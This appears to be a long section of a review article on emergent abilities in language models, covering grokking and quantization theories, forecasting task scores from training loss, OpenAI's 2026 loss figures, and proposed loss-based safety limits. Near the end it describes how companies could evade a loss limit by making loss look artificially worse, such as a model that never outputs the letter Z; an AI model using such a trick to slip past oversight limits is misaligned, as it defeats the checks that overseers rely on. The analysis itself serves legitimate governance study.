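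The jumps don't depend on right-or-wrong scoring, because the probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. But a plot of probability can hide early progress, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is too small to see on a linear axis, even though it lowers the loss on that token by 4.6 nats.

Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without the ability to the first one with it to find out what had changed. They ran both on the same prompt and copied attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They first did this for one attention head at a time. They then copied the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the probability of the answer most, which together recovered most of the difference. In the string task, one of the important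 heads attended to the previous token and another found the token to copy.

This is causal evidence that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns. However, the checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment makes the ability appear only slightly earlier. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt.

Researchers used artificial tasks to study why some attention patterns are hard to learn. In one, a transformer reads 16 random bits and produces 16 more, each of which depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The total loss dropped suddenly several times as the network learned individual output bits. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

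In another task, each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps unless it got the same kind of nudge.

Adding attention heads improved results on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads give the network more chances to find one. But adding layers made the network worse at the 16-bit task, and versions with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. A formula based only on the number of parameters is therefore too simple, because performance also depends on where in the network the parameters are added.

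The Pythia experiments are also limited by their small models, all far below a billion parameters, and by tasks much simpler than something like MMLU. The main results rest on a single prompt for each task. Across several copying prompts, the ability appeared at different steps, though the important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict.

### When extra size stops helping

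In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple language tasks. On each task, larger models learned faster only up to a certain size.

For choosing between "he" and "she", that size was 70 million parameters. For the "John and Mary" task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. In the derivation, this means γ falls to zero and can become negative. Baherwani and colleagues' largest model has 410 million parameters, which is near the point where the gains stop.

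The heads that copy the correct name formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 to 4,000 steps into a run of 143,000. An ability that forms this early will not show a threshold in finished models, because even models that learn it slowly have plenty of time to do so. Only abilities that form near the end of training can produce a threshold in this way.

Yet Baherwani and colleagues report that most seeds still lacked the "John and Mary" ability at around 124 million parameters. The two results may differ because of the scoring. Tigges and colleagues compared the logits of the two names over 70 prompts, whereas Baherwani and colleagues required "Mary" to beat every other token in the vocabulary on one prompt.

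### Many small jumps in a smooth loss curve

Ganguli and colleagues had argued that single abilities can improve suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a mathematical model of how this could happen, in which the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given piece or not. If k ranks the pieces from most to least often needed, the share of predictions that depend on piece k is

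p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the loss on a prediction is b before the model has learned the relevant piece and a afterwards. A model that has learned the n most useful pieces then has an average loss of

L = a × Σ p_k (for k ≤ n) + b × Σ p_k (for k > n) ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1))] × n^(−α)

This is a power law with a floor. For α = 0.4, a model that has learned 10 pieces lacks what it needs for about 32% of predictions, and a model that has learned 1,000 pieces lacks it for 5%. Learning the hundredth piece removes only about 0.05% of the loss that learning can remove. That drop is too small to notice on the overall curve, but a task that depends on the piece goes from failure to success.

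In the model, size and training time limit n separately. If each piece takes up c parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/c pieces, and its loss above the floor falls as N^(−α). If the time to learn piece k is proportional to 1/p_k, the same loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), where S is the number of training steps.

A larger network can hold more pieces, but it doesn't learn any of them sooner, so γ is zero. The threshold in size comes from limited capacity, and longer training would not help a network that is already full. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice.

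They tested the idea on 500 parity problems, each with its own three relevant positions, some of them much more common in the training data than others. The loss on each problem fell abruptly, but the average loss across problems followed a power law in both network size and training time. Individual problems also had a rough threshold in network size. With α = 0.4, the predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because rare problems took less time to learn than expected.

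The evidence from language models is more tentative. As Pythia models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many pieces at once. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because each size was trained only once.

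They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's correct predictions by which parts of the network they seemed to use. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result supports the theory only weakly. One group involved continuing a numerical sequence, a task similar to the numbered-list task that Baherwani and colleagues later found Pythia models learn abruptly.

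*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) concludes that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The quantization model therefore explains well how a smooth curve can contain sudden jumps, but it predicts less reliably when those jumps happen.

### Memorising and generalising circuits in competition

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues explain thresholds in size by extending Varma and colleagues' theory that grokking networks favour the more efficient circuit. They trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. Larger networks could memorise more examples but needed fewer to learn the general solution instead of memorising. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 training pairs to reach near-perfect held-out accuracy,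 while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

The two limits create four zones:

| Zone | Number of training examples | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than it can memorise | Memorises some, then starts to generalise, which raises training and held-out accuracy together |
| Ungrokking | Few enough to memorise, and below the critical amount | Memorises them all and never generalises |
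| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical amount | Memorises them all and later generalises partly |
| Grokking | Above the critical amount, but few enough to memorise | Memorises them all and later generalises fully |

This explains double descent, in which held-out error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. When the training set is small, a tiny network can't memorise every example and has to generalise a little. A medium-sized network can memorise them all, so it doesn't generalise. A larger one needs fewer examples for training to favour the general solution, so it groks.

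With 2,600 training pairs, held-out accuracy fell to zero for widths from 24 to 40 and recovered in larger networks. With 4,000 or more pairs, accuracy rose steadily with network size. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would make the dip deeper, and it did when they replaced a + b with (a + b)² on 3,000 pairs.

In this account, a network's size determines its zone, and training time determines only how far it gets within that zone. More steps would help a network generalise if it is in the grokking zone, but not if it is in the ungrokking zone.

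Huang and colleagues then produced a much larger threshold by mixing two tasks. They trained networks on 3,000 addition examples together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers, which a network can only memorise. Held-out accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times as large as those that could learn addition when trained on it alone. They argue that a network needs spare capacity after memorising the random answers to form a general circuit. When they reserved part of each network for each task, the networks learned addition at a much smaller size.

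They suggest that something similar happens in language models, which have to store many facts while learning general skills. The experiment shows that a task can have a low threshold when trained alone and a very high one when trained in a mixture. But doubling the number of random answers hardly moved the threshold, which is surprising if lack of capacity is the cause. They ran each setting three times and reported only the best result, so the graph doesn't show how reliably a network of a given size succeeds. All the experiments used small algorithmic tasks, and none used a language model trained on natural text.

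### Connecting enough examples

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trace sudden learning to the structure of the data. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which only certain things can have certain properties, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. Most of the valid pairs never appear in training, so the model has to infer from the rest which things and properties belong together.

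"A Percolation Model of Emergence" treats each pair in the training data as a link between a thing and a property. At first, the links form many small clusters. Once there are enough links, most of the clusters quickly join into a single large one, which physicists call percolation. With E things and K properties, this happens at about √(E × K) links. For 100 things and 400 properties, that is about 200 links out of 40,000 possible pairs. The language model could then infer that a man can do something it has only seen lawyers do, because other examples connect men with lawyers.

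If new links arrive at a steady rate, the ability should appear after a number of steps proportional to √(E × K), so four times as many properties should double the wait. This prediction matched the point at which the transformer got better at judging which descriptions fit which things. On the related task of unscrambling sentences, the wait grew as K^1.5 instead, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

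The jumps are abrupt drops in loss, not grokking, because the training sentences were nearly always new. Lubana and colleagues varied the data and the training time but not the model size, so their theory predicts when an ability arrives in one network, not how size affects it. The theory could explain a size threshold only if larger models needed fewer links or learned more from each sentence. Nobody has tested either possibility on this task or shown percolation in a language model trained on natural text.

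## Can new abilities be forecast from training loss?

Developers can forecast a language model's loss fairly well before training it, but it is much harder to forecast what a model with that loss will be able to do. If the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, as in the quantization model, developers cannot tell from its shape which jump comes next.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to ability

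Developers forecast a large model's loss by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to their losses and extending the curve. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss this way, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can also be used to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. The loss forecast assumes that the large model will use the same kind of data and training recipe as the small ones. If the recipe improves, the loss will be lower than forecast.

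Forecasting an ability also requires predicting a task score from the loss. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on a selection of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. On many other tasks, loss doesn't predict the score well enough for this to work.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the predictability is lost. A multiple-choice score comes from the loss in three steps:

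1. Convert the loss L on the correct option into a probability, p = e^(−L).
2. Divide p by the total probability that the model gives to all the listed options. The result is the correct option's share.
3. Score 1 if that share is the largest, and 0 otherwise.

The second step brings in the wrong options, and the loss on the correct one contains no information about them. In this invented example, most of the probability goes to words that are not among the four options:

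| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 33% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has a lower loss on the correct option, as a scaling law would predict, but gets the question wrong because it has learned which answers are plausible faster than it has learned which one is right.

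Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how consistently the score rose with training compute, using a correlation between −1 and 1. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct option, but for only about 40% when it was that option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. Using accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

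Tied scores account for part of the last drop. If the smallest of eight models gets a question wrong and the other seven get it right, the score never falls as compute increases, but the rank correlation between the two is only 0.58 because seven models are tied. Ties can't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, since shares are continuous and rarely tie.

The result also qualifies an argument that three of the same researchers made a year earlier in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. That paper used the Brier score to turn apparent jumps into smooth curves, but a smooth metric is not necessarily predictable. In the 2024 experiments, the Brier score was no easier to predict than the share it is calculated from, because both depend on the wrong options.

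Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options. They found that these vary with compute regularly enough that separate scaling laws might be possible. Gadre and colleagues (2024) claimed that averaging over many tasks gives clearer trends than any single task, but an average is not much use for forecasting one dangerous ability.

### Measuring a success rate of one in 100,000

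When a model has to write its answer, the usual obstacle is that every small model scores zero. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, dealt with this by sampling answers until one passed, a method they call PassUntil. If r of K attempts succeed, the estimated success rate is r/K. They then fitted a curve of the form

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

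where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. It has the same form as the earlier formula for exact match, but here the small models' success rates are actually measured.

Here is how a forecast would work with invented numbers:

| Parameters | Success rate | Negative logarithm of the rate | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.001% | 11.5 | Measured |
| 300 million | 1% | 4.6 | Measured |
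| 3 billion | 16% | 1.84 | Forecast |
| 30 billion | 48% | 0.74 | Forecast |

Between the two measured models, the negative logarithm falls to 40% of its value, so the forecast multiplies it by 0.4 again for each further tenfold increase. An ordinary 100-question test would almost certainly have given the smallest model a zero. The forecast is also fairly insensitive to error in that model's measured rate. If the true rate were twice as high, the forecast for the largest model would be 43% instead of 48%.

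Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used PassUntil to forecast how well it would write code, and the forecast was off by 0.05%. On another type of task, performance grew faster than any curve of this form allows. A forecast there would have been too low, which is more dangerous than an overestimate when the ability could do harm.

The method also requires many attempts. Measuring a success rate of one in 100,000 to within about a third takes ten successes, or roughly a million attempts. A computer has to be able to check the answers, and blind guessing must almost never succeed. That rules out multiple-choice tests, since guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time.

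### Finetuning small models, and how often the fits fail

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made an ability show up in weaker models by finetuning them, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. A finetuned model starts to beat chance at an earlier point in the scaling curve than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and more finetuning data moves that point earlier still. The researchers finetuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded how far the point moved, and extrapolated back to predict where a model with no finetuning would start to beat chance.

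They tested this on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed, including MMLU and the math word problems of GSM8K. In some cases, they could correctly predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. These predictions forecast a threshold using only models below it, which Wei had said was missing. But four times the compute is a small increase, and the method needs a training set for the task, so it can only forecast abilities that someone has already thought of.

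Successful forecasts are also more likely to be published than failed ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a predictable trend on only 39% of them. On the rest, scores jumped, fell with scale, or had no clear trend. Small changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend. Many of the models were small, so they may have been too weak to show a trend on the harder tasks.

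### OpenAI's loss figures

The best public evidence about the largest models comes from November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published losses, on a held-out sample of OpenAI's code, for the company's base models (models that have had only pretraining) since GPT-3.5. The loss figures below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities assume natural logarithms:

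| Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | New abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities (expected) |

The last column was filled in afterwards, except for the bottom row. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted specific abilities from these values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 would be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify an ability.

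When the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 45% to 47%. That average covers every bracket and variable name in the sample, so it doesn't show whether a model can do important new mathematics.

Those two losses also differ by only 5%, which is about the Chinchilla formula's average error in one of Videau and colleagues' tests. A forecast with that much error could not distinguish the two rows.

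The 13 models in OpenAI's series are separate networks that differ in data and training method, and OpenAI has not published their parameter counts. A new ability at 0.76 therefore can't be attributed to size. The series also can't show whether any model memorised first and generalised later, because it doesn't follow a single network through training.

### Why did the loss start falling faster?

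Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI figures. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is about seven times as steep as the first. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for this ratio as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

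The forecast depends heavily on the choice of line. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, but would take nearly three years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

Whether the recent rate will last depends on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is a one-off, and the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

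Anthropic's figures give this some support. When Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December, METR found that it also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. According to Techkoll, METR thinks one reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would then have had less catching up to do. But Anthropic measured its losses on different data, so the two curves can't be compared point by point.

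The philosopher Toby Ord has a more basic worry, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Such an artefact could arise in at least two ways.

OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If a newer tokenizer splits it into 900 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, even though the model predicts the file just as well. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary of GPT-4's, so it probably produces fewer tokens. The change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early part of the curve look too flat, but it can't explain a drop that began in 2026.

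The other possibility is that newer models train on more code, which would make their loss on code fall faster than their loss on text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested how much the choice of text matters in open-weight models. Losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture were strongly correlated, and the main results barely changed when the mix of text changed. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models may have shifted towards code more than the open ones did.

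### Reinforcement learning breaks the link

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still improved a great deal in that time, mostly through what happens after pretraining. Anyone forecasting abilities from loss alone would have expected very little of this progress.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI used it to teach o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

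Pretraining loss can't measure o3's gains, because they come from the thousands of tokens the model writes and uses to reach an answer. OpenAI also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news. At Anthropic, Kaplan has seen large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increase capability scores while leaving the loss almost unchanged.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of its four measures of capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. Several things changed within the same few months, including the amount of computing that models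 use while answering, so the timing doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed by itself.

In 2026, by contrast, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but two broad indices of capability, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching acceleration. Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think that scores depend on both the quality of the base model and how effectively the finished model uses extra output tokens, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted from one to the other.

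Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, 2 points come from a better base model and 12 from better use of its output. In the second, 10 come from the base model and 4 from better use of its output. Loss would fall much faster in the second year, even though the index rose at the same rate in both.

The note offers a hypothesis, and METR says its notes get less review than its reports. The hypothesis could be tested with a version of the index that allowed only very short answers. If the researchers are right, that version should have risen slowly until early 2026 and faster since.

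Ivanov has put a number on the part of progress that loss leaves out. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from two quantities, the loss of its base model and its release date:

score = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the loss is adjusted so that it does not depend on the tokenizer. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. If two models had the same loss but were released a year apart, the newer one would score 6.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that progress would have happened with no improvement in loss.

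This is the most useful attempt so far to connect loss with ability, because it shows that loss is still very informative after accounting for release date. But it predicts a general index, not any particular ability. It is also based on 19 models from an 18-month period, and it describes existing models instead of forecasting new ones.

### Limits on loss and limits on compute

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose a safety measure. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone.

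A loss limit has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute because companies keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, nearly doubling each year. At that rate, a compute limit would have to be almost halved each year to hold ability steady. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3, so the factor could be quite different for the largest models.

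A limit on loss would block those gains, because a better recipe lowers the loss, but it would not block gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, freezing the loss would leave progress running at about 52% of its normal speed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether it would apply. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more money into everything else, which might raise the figure. But reinforcement learning might run out of easy gains on a base model that never improves, which would lower it.

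Kaplan worries about the first of these. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the pause finding better training methods, then move much faster once the limit was lifted.

Companies could also get around a limit by making their loss look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. A subtler version of this trick might be hard for an outsider to detect.

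To share a limit on loss, companies would have to agree on a common text that none of them trains on, and measure loss per character instead of per token. Anthropic could not compare its models against a loss of 0.70 measured on OpenAI's private code. Patel and Han had trained their own models on different data, so they compared them by their scores on ten benchmarks instead of by loss.

The largest difficulty with a loss limit is choosing the number. Because nobody can say which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70, nobody can say that 0.72 is safe. A company's model could gain a dangerous ability while its loss is still well above the limit, especially after reinforcement learning, so staying above the limit doesn't show that a model is harmless.

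Training loss can work as a signal to stop and test, even if no one can predict which abilities will appear, as long as lower loss tends to bring new ones. Loss is available throughout pretraining, so a company could pause a run whenever loss fell to a preset limit, give that checkpoint the same reinforcement learning and tools that the finished model would get, and look for dangerous abilities before continuing. This would shrink the untested gap between one model and the next, which Ganguli and colleagues saw as the main danger. If the limits were 0.02 apart, OpenAI would have reached a new one about every 11 months at its old rate of progress, and about every seven weeks since February 2026.
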